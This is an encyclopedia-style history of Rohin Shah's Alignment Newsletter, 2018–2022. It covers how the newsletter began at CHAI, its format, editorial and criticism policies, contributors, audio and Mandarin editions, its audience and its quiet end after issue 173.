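# The Alignment Newsletter by Rohin Shah, 2018–2022

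## What the newsletter was and how it began

The Alignment Newsletter was an email publication in which Rohin Shah, a computer scientist, summarized new work on AI alignment and gave his opinion of it. It ran for 173 numbered issues, from 9 April 2018 to July 2022. Other people contributed summaries, but Shah wrote most of the text. He intended the newsletter for technical researchers in the field.

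AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Designers usually have to put a goal into a form that a machine can use, such as a reward function, which is a formula that scores what the machine does. The formula rarely covers everything they want. In a paper that opened Shah's *The Alignment Newsletter #3* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield likened the problem to writing a contract. No contract can specify the right behaviour for every situation, but people make do with incomplete ones because both parties have a common-sense understanding of what society will and will not accept. They concluded that an AI system would have to learn that understanding before an incomplete statement of its goal could be good enough.

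Shah was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, when the newsletter began, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alignment Newsletter* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. He later joined the AI company DeepMind. At Berkeley he belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group concerned with keeping AI systems beneficial to people. He worked there with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, according to the description of a podcast interview, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*. He later estimated that he had spent about a year and a half in AI safety when the newsletter turned one, so he was roughly six months into the subject at launch. His earlier research had involved probabilistic programming languages. A newcomer has to read widely anyway, and Shah was already writing summaries of papers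 for his own notes.

The reading was hard to collect because it was spread across many sites. Academic papers went up on arXiv, an open repository where machine-learning researchers post their work, often before a journal or conference accepts it. Laboratories such as OpenAI announced results on their own blogs. Much of the thinking about alignment appeared only as posts on personal sites or on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted mainly to human reasoning. In the LessWrong listing for early April 2018, still available on GreaterWrong (an alternative way of browsing the site), "Can corrigibility be learned safely?", a post on whether an AI system can learn to accept correction, appears among posts about declining insect numbers, a seder in New York and the different words for love. The Alignment Forum, a specialist site that shares its posts with LessWrong, opened during the newsletter's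 first year. Shah published the newsletter on both sites and by email.

Some organizations already sent out round-ups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, included news and links from elsewhere in its bulletin. MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) gave a new OpenAI paper on interpretable machine learning a single line, and listed two essays by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano by title only. Subscribers learned that the work existed, but had to open it to find out what it contained and whether it was worth reading. Shah wanted to fill that gap, and above all to tell technical researchers about areas outside their own subfield, which he assumed they knew too little about. The field was small enough for one person to write for nearly all of it. A year later, he guessed that there were something like 100 or 200 technical safety and policy researchers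 in total.

### From a seminar to a public launch

At one of CHAI's seminars, someone suggested that the members take turns finding new research papers and sending them to each other. Shah already had a system for doing this, so he volunteered to do the whole job. To save his colleagues more time, he added a quick summary of each paper and a note on when it would be worth reading.

CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) describes the newsletter as "incubated at CHAI during 2018". Shah wrote it only for CHAI for a little under two months before the launch, starting around mid-February, judging by the launch date. He sent five emails in that time and called them weekly, though they went out less often.

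By the fourth internal issue, Shah had realized that he could not summarize every link he found, and from then on he sent some without a summary. During the trial he also sorted the items into more categories. The public version kept both changes. He considered going public quite early, since his colleagues found the emails useful, but he held back because the newsletter still seemed unfinished.

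Shah waited partly because he thought of "people's willingness to try out new things" as a common resource, which any new project draws on and a bad one uses up. A researcher who signs up for a poor newsletter and gives up on it will be slower to try the next one, even if someone else writes it. Testing on colleagues let Shah make his early mistakes without using up that goodwill. He saw a resemblance to the standard startup advice to release a product quickly and see whether anyone wants it, but he argued for more planning than that advice implies. He reasoned that startup founders face fierce competition and so do not worry about using up a resource they share with their rivals.

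Before launching, Shah privately committed to keeping the newsletter going for at least six months, even if he stopped believing in it, provided that most other people still found it worthwhile. If it failed, he wanted people to learn something from the failure, for instance that nobody wants to read a newsletter about AI alignment. People learn nothing like that from a newsletter that ends because its author got bored, but they still become warier of the next one. Shah thought his own launch would have been much harder if two to five earlier newsletters had already fizzled out. He did not commit to the weekly schedule, and felt free to let an issue slip when other work was more pressing. After a year he replaced the six-month commitment with a rolling three-month one, so that he would give three months' notice before stopping.

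It is hard to judge how much this forethought mattered. Shah could not name any good outcome of the six-month promise, though he still thought he had been right to make it. He also warned that he was surely rationalizing some of his early decisions in hindsight. There is stronger evidence that the internal trial helped, because it led to definite changes before any outsider saw the newsletter. Shah's one clear regret about the preparation was that he had not studied existing newsletters such as Import AI, a weekly on AI in general that included many of its author's opinions. He thought that doing so might have shown him the value of opinions and fuller summaries from the start. Instead, he gradually adopted them over the first couple of months.

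The first public issue is timestamped 4:00 PM on 9 April 2018 on GreaterWrong, and Shah's announcement is timestamped 9:16 PM the same day. The email edition went to only two addresses, Shah's own and a test recipient's. Shah explained in the announcement that the CHAI emails had proved useful enough to make public, and he added public versions of the five internal emails to the archive. By the following Monday, when the second issue came out, 141 people had subscribed.

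### The parts of an issue

The third issue, dated 23 April 2018, shows the early layout. It opens with "Highlights", the items Shah most wanted alignment researchers to know about. The three highlights are the paper on incomplete contracts, a post explaining one of Christiano's research proposals, and the results of a prize for alignment research. Five more sections follow. "Technical AI alignment" is split into subfields, including reward learning (how a machine can infer what people want) and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealized decision-makers). "Near-term concerns" and "AI strategy and policy" are short. "AI capabilities" covers progress in AI generally, whether or not it relates to safety, and "News" closes the issue. Each highlight appears again under its category, with a pointer back to the top, so that a reader who goes straight to one subfield does not miss it.

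A full entry in Shah's third issue consists of a title, the authors, a summary of about a paragraph and a separate paragraph headed "My opinion". The opinion can be as short as the two sentences on the contracts paper, in which Shah welcomes the link to an established field of research and picks out the part about common sense. Some entries end with a line of prerequisites or further reading, which helps readers from other subfields. The entry for the post on Christiano's proposal, for example, lists an introduction to iterated distillation and amplification as a prerequisite. This is a scheme for building a capable AI system in repeated rounds, each of which trains a new system to imitate a person working with the help of the previous one.

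Many of the issue's 21 items got much less than this. Eleven have summaries, and nine of those also have opinions. Nine more are bare links, a practice Shah had adopted during the trial, and the last refers readers to Import AI. The material ranges from mathematical posts on the forums and papers on reinforcement learning to a congressional subcommittee's hearing on AI policy and an essay by the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan on the hype around AI. Rosie Campbell, a colleague of Shah's at CHAI, recommended the newsletter in *Ai Newsletters* (2018) and singled out the highlights, its opening section, as handy for "those short on time".

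Shah wrote everything in the third issue himself, so he had no need to sign the entries. The first summary in his *Alignment Newsletter #28* (2018), published on 15 October, is marked "summarized by Dan H", for Dan Hendrycks, one of the first two people to join Shah as a summarizer. Signatures then became standard. Later issues also began with a standing note directing readers to the database of all past summaries.

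The titles changed more slowly. In Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* archive (2018), the titles of the earliest issues give a number and a date, and most of those after July 2018 give only a number. From issue 54, in the newsletter's second year, Shah used a headline taken from the contents, such as "Boxing a finite-horizon AI system to keep it unambitious" for that issue. The headline gave people who came across an issue on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum some idea of its contents. A few later issues covered a single subject, such as a long report that used comparisons with biology to forecast when transformative AI might arrive.

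In 2019 Shah complained that the email was "a giant wall of text" and asked for a volunteer to improve its design, as long as the change took him no more than about half an hour a week. The new design came in March 2020.

The last issue, number 173, still opens with highlights. The first entry, labelled "summarized by Rohin", is on Gopher, a family of DeepMind language models whose largest member has 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Judging from a small sample of four issues, most of the newsletter's growth in length seems to have come in the first six months. The forum's software estimated a reading time of four minutes for the first issue, seven for the third and ten for the twenty-eighth. MyPodcastData, a podcast catalogue, lists the audio version of the last issue at 16 minutes and 43 seconds, which at an ordinary speaking pace is about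 as much text as a ten-minute read. This agrees with Shah's impression in 2021 that his summaries had become longer and fewer, leaving an issue about as long as before.

### Dates and number of issues

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2018 (approximate) | Shah starts the internal emails at CHAI |
| 9 April 2018 | First public issue |
| Summer 2019 | Issues come out every two weeks |
| March 2020 | New design |
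| April 2021 | Issue 145 marks three years |
| July 2022 | Issue 173, the last |

The archive contains issues numbered 1 to 173 without a gap, plus two unnumbered retrospectives that Shah wrote after the first and third years. The audio version of the last issue came out on 21 July 2022, according to the listing in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

Shah described the newsletter as weekly to the end, but he published 173 issues, 51 fewer than a strictly weekly schedule would have produced between the first and the last. At the three-year mark he was puzzled to find himself at number 145 when he should have reached 157. He remembered skipping a couple of weeks but had forgotten that he published fortnightly in the summer of 2019, when he could not finish an issue of normal length every week. The other 39 missing issues were all from the final fifteen months, and issue 172 was titled "Sorry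 for the long hiatus!"

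## How papers were chosen, summarized and judged

### Finding and choosing the work

In the first year, Shah found new work through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for sorting through new arXiv papers. Arxiv Sanity was his main source of academic work, but by April 2019 it had basically stopped working for him, and he did not know why. Twitter had also got worse. Shah suspected that its software had learned to show him attention-grabbing or controversial posts, although he tried not to click on them. He asked readers for alternatives. One suggested making a Twitter list of people who post relevant papers and reading it in date order to bypass the recommendations. Another suggested the paper recommendations on Google Scholar's homepage. If the trouble continued, Shah thought he might summarize academic papers that interested him, whether or not they were new.

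Shah thought he could decide fairly accurately in about five minutes whether an item belonged in the newsletter, but reading and summarizing it took much longer. By August 2019, he had a backlog of more than 100 articles that he would probably have wanted to send out, he wrote in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (2019).

Shah's fullest account of how he chose papers came in issue 149 in 2021, after a couple of people asked for one in a reader survey. His archive titles the issue "The newsletter's editorial policy". He wrote that he was describing how he currently made decisions, not committing to a policy.

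To be included, an article had to present a conceptually new idea that had not yet appeared in the newsletter, with decent evidence that the idea was true, useful or worth considering. Shah therefore usually would not cover a replication, though he could imagine doing so if he had doubted the original result. He also looked for a plausible way the new knowledge might help an alignment researcher. He covered general progress in machine learning because he thought a good understanding of how AI develops should be very useful for alignment work.

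At first only a few subfields seemed relevant to Shah, especially reward learning, and he tried to cover most of the good work in them. As he learned more, many more subfields seemed promising, and he could not keep up with them all. By 2021 he relied heavily on quick, intuitive judgments of how exciting a paper was likely to be. He still tried to cover almost every good new paper or post that directly discussed alignment, but he left out many good ones that were relevant to alignment without discussing it directly.

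To choose highlights, Shah asked whether most technical alignment researchers would find an article useful to read. He said, for example, that he probably would not highlight a paper of practical tips for training systems on human feedback, even if it were excellent and had a large impact, because many researchers do not work with those systems.

By 2021 the newsletter had fewer summaries, although the field was publishing more, because Shah had become more selective. His views had settled soon after the newsletter's first anniversary. In 2021 he still felt good about what he had said in a conversation from August 2019, but he doubted that in August 2019 he would have endorsed his views from a year earlier. He now had firmer opinions about what alignment researchers needed to know, and he chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his understanding of the subject. He acknowledged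 that other researchers would probably have chosen quite different articles, especially from the academic literature. He still thought the newsletter was a pretty good overview of the field, but not as good as it used to be.

The newsletter covered little agent foundations work because Shah found much of it hard to understand. In issue 94, the section on the subject contains only the title of one post and its author's name, Jessica Taylor.

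Shah therefore warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He argued that this would be a mistake even for someone who deferred to him completely, because he often misjudged how important a piece of work was by his own standards. He was also choosing what other researchers would benefit from hearing about, which can differ from what benefits the world. For example, steady progress on a known problem might matter a great deal but contain little that people in other subfields needed to know. A researcher whose paper never appeared could not tell whether Shah thought it was weak, found it too specialized or had not got round to it.

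### The database and the script

Shah kept a spreadsheet of his reading before the first public issue. It replaced a Google Doc, and he wrote a script to generate the newsletter email from the spreadsheet. In 2019 he told readers to think of him as the maintainer of a giant spreadsheet who "incidentally also sends out a changelog" (a list of the changes in a new version of software) every week.

Someone reviewing the literature on a topic could go to the relevant category in the spreadsheet and use the summaries to decide which papers to read in full. Someone who came across an unfamiliar paper could search for its title to see what Shah had thought of it. Readers could also search for a concept to find related writing. Shah thought this was most useful for ideas from outside academia, since Google Scholar already covered academic ones. He used the spreadsheet himself a couple of times a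 week, often to remind himself of his own opinion. He expected other people to find it less useful, because he had devised the categories and read far more than a typical researcher.

Shah wrote the script himself, so he could add whatever checks he needed. The script stopped with an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary. It also accepted only two summarizers' names, "Dan H" for Hendrycks and "Richard" for Richard Ngo, the other early contributor. If the name was left blank, the summary was Shah's. When Ngo joined in September 2018, Shah only had to add a column for the summarizer's name and change a few lines of code. He valued this ability to adapt the system to unforeseen needs more than the time that automation saved.

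One such need was linking to earlier issues. Shah copied the links by hand for months before he realized, with some embarrassment, that the script could do it, and he created a tag for the purpose. In 2021, for example, he drafted an entry on AI Safety Papers, Ozzie Gooen's app for exploring a database of AI safety work, and included a tag with the title of an earlier entry about that database. The published entry has a link marked "AN #130" in place of the tag, so readers know which issue to open for background.

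The spreadsheet never became a complete record of the field. In 2019 it had no content from before 2018, and it had the same gap in agent foundations. Shah considered paying people to summarize everything, or letting anyone submit summaries while he wrote the opinions, but decided that a more comprehensive spreadsheet was not valuable enough to justify either. He planned to keep adding links to all the papers, even though some would not have summaries.

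### Summaries and opinions

Shah limited each summary to things the authors would agree with. He usually left out claims he thought were wrong, but if one was central to the article, he kept it and usually explained his disagreement in the opinion. He often let authors comment on both the summary and the opinion, and they tended to be happy with them apart from a few specific quibbles. Because he usually left out lesser claims he considered mistaken, a summary could make a paper look sounder than he thought it was.

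Shah distinguished two kinds of summary. In what he called an advertisement, he stated the problem and the results so that readers could decide whether to read the paper. His entry in issue 94 on interviews with researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI risk comes close to this, since he named three takeaways and sent readers to the original post for the details. In an explanation, he also set out the key insights behind the results, giving examples and defining jargon, so that readers could learn them without opening the paper.

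Issue 149 has a good explanation of a robotics paper by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues. Suppose a robot passes a person on the right, and its designers want it to pass on the left but can change its path only by small nudges. Somewhere between the two routes, the nudged path runs straight into the person. Cao, Kwon and colleagues argued that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained system to a new task through small changes to its parameters, can get stuck in the same way if collisions carry a large penalty. They recommended training first in a simulation without the penalty, then gradually restoring the penalty. In several robotics experiments, this was significantly faster than other methods.

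In his opinion on the paper, Shah questioned the step in the argument that small changes to the parameters always produce small changes in the path. He suggested that a large network might compute both routes and then select one, in which case a tiny change could change which one it selects.

At the launch, Shah mainly wanted to help researchers decide what to read. Over time, his summaries did less to advertise papers and more to explain them. He often aimed to make his summary of a paper more useful than its abstract, introduction and conclusion together. He took this furthest in issues on a single subject, such as number 121, on the biological forecasting report, and number 127, on Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. Cartesian frames belong to agent foundations, so Shah did sometimes cover that subfield in depth. In the 2021 survey,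 readers rated the long summaries lowest of the newsletter's components, which surprised him because people had praised them unprompted. He said he would still give a full issue to something like the forecasting report, but might write something shorter about infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can reason about a world too complex for it to model exactly.

Shah thought that opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued that many papers are written more to impress than to inform, and that even honest authors write up ideas they already believe are important, so the literature as a whole leans positive. A researcher who had no part in the work can give readers from other subfields a better sense of how much it matters. Shah recognized that this left a problem with his own research and had no obvious solution. Issue 149 includes a paper he co-wrote on inferring what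 people want from the state they have left the world in. He mentioned in the summary that he was an author and gave no opinion.

Shah's summaries sometimes included his opinions. In issue 173, he picked out what was most interesting "to me" about one paper and named the method he liked best in another. His growing confidence in his own views was a bigger problem for the summaries. In the call for contributors, he admitted that he had become worse at reading other people's posts from their authors' point of view. He expected that, without a lot of effort, he would do worse than before on an ideological Turing test, in which someone tries to state an opposing position well enough to pass as one of its supporters. He hoped that more writers would bring in more points of view.

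### The rule against strong criticism

From the start, Shah avoided strongly criticizing specific research, because he had found that his criticisms were often too strong or rested on a misunderstanding. When he had a negative impression of a paper, he thought there was about a 90% chance that talking to its authors would improve his impression. He expected this to be true for any summarizer, because authors know more about why their approach might work than they manage to write down. He also wanted to avoid alienating people. So many people in the field read the newsletter that his errors might spread, so he wanted to give space to views he disagreed with.

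The 90% figure was Shah's guess about his own reactions. Talking to authors may well correct misunderstandings, but a friendly conversation also makes it harder to stay critical of their work, so the more favorable opinion that results is not always more accurate.

Shah conceded that the rule had drawbacks. Because he was not saying everything he believed, he was more likely to give a false impression by accident. Disagreement is also one of the main ways a field makes progress, though he thought it could happen elsewhere. He expressed stronger disagreements on the Alignment Forum, in messages and in person. He also suspected that livelier arguments would have attracted more readers, but was not sure he wanted those readers. One reader found the rule sensible for a newsletter but said it made him feel less need to comment and correct things.

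Shah entered everything in one spreadsheet, and the script produced a private edition with his strong critiques for his colleagues at CHAI and a public edition without them. Public readers therefore could not tell whether a lukewarm opinion was all he had to say or the mild part of something harsher. Leaving out the critiques also worked against one of his reasons for writing opinions, since he already considered the literature too positive.

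The newsletter did publish milder criticism. The first entry in issue 94 covers a post in which John Wentworth argued that the central problem of alignment is translating between human concepts and those of an AI system. Shah liked this view but doubted that translation was the central problem. If it were, he wrote, he would rather give the system an off switch or an undo button, but he thought such measures were not enough because the system is optimizing for something. In the same issue, a contributor who signed as Zach praised a paper on learning by imitation but pointed out that it lacked an ablation, a test in which researchers remove parts of a method to see which ones matter.

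### An example: the Chinchilla paper

The second highlight of the last issue shows how these practices worked together. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how developers should divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. After training over 400 models, they reported that size and text should grow in step, so that a model twice as large gets twice as many tokens (words or parts of words). They concluded that the large models of the time were "significantly undertrained". To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and about four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks.

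Shah put these main points into a single paragraph, which works as an advertisement. He then told readers that they could skip to the opinion, because the rest was quantitative detail. In the explanation that follows, C is the computation, N is the best number of parameters and D is the best number of tokens. Shah assumed, as the paper does, that N grows in proportion to Cᵃ and D in proportion to Cᵇ. The computation needed for training is proportional to N × D, so a and b must add up to 1, which leaves the size of a to be found.

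Shah explained his favorite of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used to estimate the exponent a. For each of nine computation budgets, they trained models of different sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too large for the budget sees too little text and one that is too small cannot make full use of what it sees. They fitted a parabola to the results for each budget to find the best size, then worked out how this size, N, grows with the amount of computation, C. This gave a = 0.49, and the other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.46.

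Shah rounded the exponents a and b to 0.5 and calculated that, with ten times the computation, a developer should train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. Under the earlier scaling law, from 2020, the model would have been 5.5 times as large and trained on only 1.8 times as much text. The abstract contains neither the exponents nor this comparison.

Shah's rounding hides some disagreement between the methods. For Gopher's budget, two of them gave a model of 63 or 67 billion parameters and the third gave one of 40 billion. He also did not explain why the earlier researchers had reached a different answer. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which controls the size of each update during training. The earlier team had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, whatever the amount of text, which made training on less text look less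 effective than it was.

In his opinion on the paper, Shah considered what the result meant for forecasts of transformative AI, which the abstract does not discuss. Someone extrapolating from recent progress should expect transformative AI sooner, because developers could now get better performance from the same computation. The forecasting method based on biology, which Shah had covered in issue 121, was harder to update. It starts from an estimate of how many parameters a transformative system would need, and training a model of a given size now seemed to take more computation. Updating only the computation would push the forecast later, but Shah was unsure whether the estimated number of parameters should change too.

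A reader replied on the forum that the result suggested human brains were undertrained too, so an AI system might match people with far fewer parameters than the brain has. Shah called this another reasonable way to update, but added the counterargument that biological learning may be more efficient than artificial learning. For researchers who didn't study language models, the opinion and this exchange were probably more useful than the summary, because they connected a result about training compute to a question many of them cared about.

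Developers came to know the paper's advice as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run may deliberately train a small one on far more text. The survey calls such models overtrained and describes Gopher, with about one token per parameter, as undertrained.

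Shah had mixed up these two words. The summary on the podcast's page for the issue, Alignment Newsletter (2022), describes existing models as "significantly overtrained", the opposite of what Hoffmann and colleagues had found. The same reader who raised the point about brains asked whether he had meant "undertrained". Another tried to defend the original wording, arguing that a model with too little text per parameter has too many parameters for its text. Shah replied that he had just meant "undertrained", and corrected the forum version. A careful reader could have caught the mistake from the summary's next sentence, where Chinchilla does better with fewer parameters and more text.

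Shah tried to catch errors before publication by consulting authors and by posting some drafts as comments on the forum, as he did with the entry on AI Safety Papers. A reader had asked in 2019 for a chance to correct summaries before they went to email subscribers. The Chinchilla mistake was found only after publication, and the podcast page still has the wrong word.

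## Who produced it, in which forms, and why it stopped

### The hours

In the first year, each issue took Shah about 15 hours. His summaries got longer during the year, but his hours hardly changed because Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks took over some of the writing. In April 2019, he estimated that an issue took 15 to 20 hours in total, including two to five hours of work by Ngo and Hendrycks. He also estimated that he had spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter by then, which is consistent with 52 issues at about 15 hours each.

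Shah would have read and summarized many of the papers anyway, so he separately estimated the "extra hours" he spent only because the newsletter existed. At first these made up four or five of the 15 hours he spent each week, since he was new to the field and wanted to read a lot for his own benefit. A year later an issue took him no longer, but the extra hours had risen to between eight and ten because he was less inclined to read so many papers.

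The newsletter took Shah 300 or 400 extra hours over the whole year. He said this was about as long as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the papers, blog posts and talks. One project was on inferring what people want from the state of the world, and the other was on learning people's biases. The figure is rough because it depends on his guess about how much he would have read without the newsletter.

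By August 2019 issues were coming out every other week. Shah explained that he had become more optimistic about his other work and that reading papers was less useful to him than when he started. The number of new papers was also growing. The newsletter had begun as a by-product of his reading as a newcomer, and it became more of a burden as he gained experience.

### The contributors

Ngo volunteered in September 2018 and wrote on various topics. Hendrycks joined soon afterwards and focused on robustness (whether a system keeps working when conditions change) and uncertainty (how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy). In April 2019 Shah doubted that he could keep delegating work, because he expected problems with coordination and quality, but he advertised for help four months later.

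One of the two jobs in Shah's call for contributors was publisher. The publisher would turn the finished summaries into an issue, send it out for proofreading, correct the typos and update the database. This took Shah about half an hour per issue, but he hoped a publisher would also improve the design, test different versions on readers and publicize the newsletter, which would bring the total to one to three hours a week. He soon had so many offers that he added a note saying he would be shocked if none worked out.

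In the other job, contributors would choose articles that interested them and write both the summary and the opinion. Shah wanted people who were likely to produce at least 20 summaries over time, including four in the first month so that he could train the writers. A specialist in a subject the newsletter rarely covered, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), could instead cover that subject for at least six months. Applicants needed only basic familiarity with the arguments about AI safety, but they had to write a sample summary and opinion, which Shah thought would take one to four hours. He called the scheme experimental and gave it about an 80% chance of becoming long-term.

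Shah could not promise to pay contributors. He expected he could get a grant to do so, but there was some risk that the paperwork and taxes would take up the time they saved him. He could offer practice in analytical writing, a reason to read papers and some feedback, though he did not know how much of the feedback would be about AI safety rather than prose. He also mentioned reputation as a possible benefit, since the newsletter had made him well known in some communities, but he did not know whether it would do the same for contributors.

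Five weeks later, CHAI announced that everyone who helped with the newsletter could now choose to be paid. The newsletter had eight active summarizers, a formal application process and standardized procedures, and Georg Arndt had taken over from Shah as publisher. The number of summarizers fits Shah's later statement that he took on six people after the call, in addition to Ngo and Hendrycks. Zach, who criticized the imitation-learning paper in issue 94, also contributed to the newsletter.

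By April 2021 Arndt, who was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, shared the publishing and organizing with Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports academic research. Nine people besides Shah could in theory write for the newsletter, but more than half had stopped and the rest wrote only occasionally, so Shah was again writing most of it himself.

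Shah still thought the recruitment had worked. The newsletter had returned to a weekly schedule, he was spending less time on it, and the contributors had been even easier to train than he expected. Most of the new contributors wrote a fair number of good summaries before they effectively left. He would have had to recruit periodically to replace them, and he chose not to. By then he was covering fewer articles and had come to see the newsletter as about his own views. He was still happy to take on anyone who would commit to about 20 summaries.

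The scheme succeeded while it lasted, judged by the newsletter's schedule and Shah's hours. It did less for his other aim of bringing in a wider range of opinions, because that depended on the contributors staying. It also left the newsletter dependent on one person's motivation. Shah signed every summary in the last issue, according to the text on the Alignment Newsletter podcast page.

A reader on the EA Forum suggested a way around this. He thought that Shah was starting to work more as an editor than as an author, and that editing the newsletter could be, or could soon become, a full-time job. He proposed setting up a small publishing organization or moving the newsletter into an existing one. He preferred a new one, despite the extra work, because readers would worry less about getting the "spin" of DeepMind or any other employer. Shah kept the newsletter as a personal project and told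 readers that it represented his views, not DeepMind's. The concern about spin was reasonable, since the last issue dealt mainly with DeepMind's language models.

### The podcast

Robert Miles recorded the audio version. The interview podcast Clearer Thinking introduces him as a science communicator who specializes in AI safety and has a YouTube channel on the subject. He has also helped organizations such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute explain their work.

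Each episode is a reading of one issue and has the same number and title. The notes for recent episodes reproduce the issue's text. On Shah's Apple Podcasts listing, the episode for issue 172, which contained only announcements, lasts six minutes.

Some issues were hard to turn into audio. Number 163 explains finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical theory of how to infer causes from data. Shah's main example, which is reproduced on his podcast listing, sorts six foods and drinks by type and by temperature, then writes the result as sets nested three deep. A listener would probably need the text as well to follow the brackets.

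It is less clear when the podcast began or how many episodes there are. An audio version probably existed by April 2019, because a reader who commented on Shah's retrospective of that month mentioned "reading (or listening to)" the issues. Shah's page on Podbean, a podcast directory, shows exactly 100 episodes, but this is more likely to be the maximum that the feed displays than the total. If it were the total, and Miles had recorded every issue, the podcast would have started with issue 74, in late 2019.

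### The Mandarin translations

By April 2019, Xiaohu Zhu had offered to translate the newsletter into Mandarin. Zhu posted the translations on a separate site, and Shah copied them to the newsletter's main page. Shah hoped they would bring the newsletter to AI researchers in China and asked readers to help spread it there.

The translations were still available three years later. In a 2022 EA Forum discussion of alignment resources in China, one participant said that Vael Gates had included them in a list of resources for AI researchers. Another had the impression that new translations were going straight onto the English website, and Zhu replied that the newsletter was now in sync. Neither said how many issues had been translated.

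It is unclear how many people in China read the translations. Shah gave no figures for Chinese readers in his first retrospective and did not mention the translations in his second. Stuart Russell's book on AI alignment, *Human Compatible*, also came out in Chinese, and the chairperson of the Beijing Academy of AI, one of the country's leading laboratories, endorsed it. No similar endorsement of the newsletter has turned up.

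Shah did reach a Chinese audience in another way, by speaking in a lecture series on AI alignment held by Concordia, an organization that promotes the safe development of AI and focuses on China. One of Concordia's analysts called the series the country's first on the subject. The same analyst reported that interest in AI safety was growing among Chinese researchers, but that many of them worked on robustness and interpretability rather than on specifying goals. The newsletter covered all three, so some of it would have been relevant to them, but it is unclear whether they saw it. Someone who later looked through Chinese forums on AI safety found mostly expatriates and people living outside China, who usually posted in English.

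### How it ended

The newsletter slowed down well before it stopped. Shah published 18 issues in the 22 weeks after issue 145 in April 2021, but only eight in the next 20 weeks. The last of these was number 171, on disagreements between optimists and pessimists about alignment, and its audio version is dated 23 January 2022. These dates come from the podcast listing and may be slightly later than those of the emails.

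No issue came out for more than five months after that. In May 2022 the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on the newsletter still described Shah as running it and writing most of the content. The entry listed over 2,600 subscribers, somewhat more than the newsletter had a year earlier, so he had not stopped for lack of an audience.

Issue 172, "Sorry for the long hiatus!", followed on 5 July. Shah explained that he had been too busy to write the newsletter. He added that, realistically, he had also been "a bit tired of writing it" and had lacked motivation. He intended to start again but could not commit to a weekly schedule.

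The issue did not take much writing, as it has no summaries of research papers, only 12 short notices of things whose deadlines had not yet passed. Most are job advertisements. The others are a survey, a bounty for ideas for an alignment contest, and a competition with a $250,000 prize pool for finding tasks at which language models get worse as they get larger. Readers still seem to have been glad to see it. In Shah's archive on LessWrong, it has a score of 54, the highest for any numbered issue since number 69 in 2019.

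Sixteen days later, Shah published issue 173, a full issue and the last one. He did not say in it that he was stopping, and the archive has no closing post. No later announcement has been found.

Shah's reasons for stopping therefore have to be inferred from issue 172. Lack of time and motivation would explain the end as well as they explain the hiatus, and they fit the earlier rise in his extra hours. He may never have decided to stop. He had told readers in 2019 that he would give three months' notice, but he would have had no reason to give it if he still expected to write another issue.

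The newsletter seems to have ended partly because of the loss of interest that Shah had worried about at the launch. But by then it had run for more than four years, far longer than the six months he first committed to.

Shah's EA Forum profile lists him as a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety team. The profile is undated and may be old, since he still writes in it that he summarizes recent work in the Alignment Newsletter.

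## What readers gained and how well that is known

The newsletter may have helped outsiders, and specialists in one part of alignment research, see who was working on what in the field and why. In April 2019, however, Shah listed five possible benefits of the newsletter and had doubts about most of them.

Shah guessed that most of the value came from his original aim of telling technical researchers about other subfields, but thought it entirely possible that the newsletter had no such effect. Newcomers might also use it to learn the subject without a mentor. He had expected this benefit to be small but was no longer sure. He was fairly confident that the newsletter improved the reputations of AI safety, CHAI and himself among other AI researchers, but that alone would not have justified the hours he spent. Subscribers outside the field presumably benefited too, but he didn't know how, so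 he counted that benefit as zero.

Shah's best guess was that the newsletter was worth producing, mainly because people in the field kept thanking him for it. He thought there was a real chance he would change his mind if he found out what each of them got from it, and he was just as uncertain two years later.

### The audience

The newsletter had 889 subscribers on 5 April 2019, 520 of whom joined during seven bursts of growth. The launch announcement probably caused the first two bursts. The largest of the others, 112 people in a week, followed a tweet by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about his favorite newsletters. Rosie Campbell's recommendation brought in about 36 people. After that the newsletter spread by word of mouth, and by April 2021 it had 2,443 subscribers. The figure of over 2,600 for May 2022 is less reliable than it looks, because the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry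 had already given that number for December 2021, and its editors later changed the date twice without changing the number.

Even in 2019 the subscriber list was several times larger than the field, which Shah estimated at 100 to 200 people. To find out who else was on the list, he looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. He had met eight of them and heard of two more.

| Shah's description | Subscribers in the sample |
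|---|---|
| Researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 |
| Could not be found easily | 5 |
| Members of the existential-risk community | 4 |
| Students | 3 |
| People interested in AI and existential risk | 3 |
| AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk | 2 |
| People involved with AI startups | 2 |

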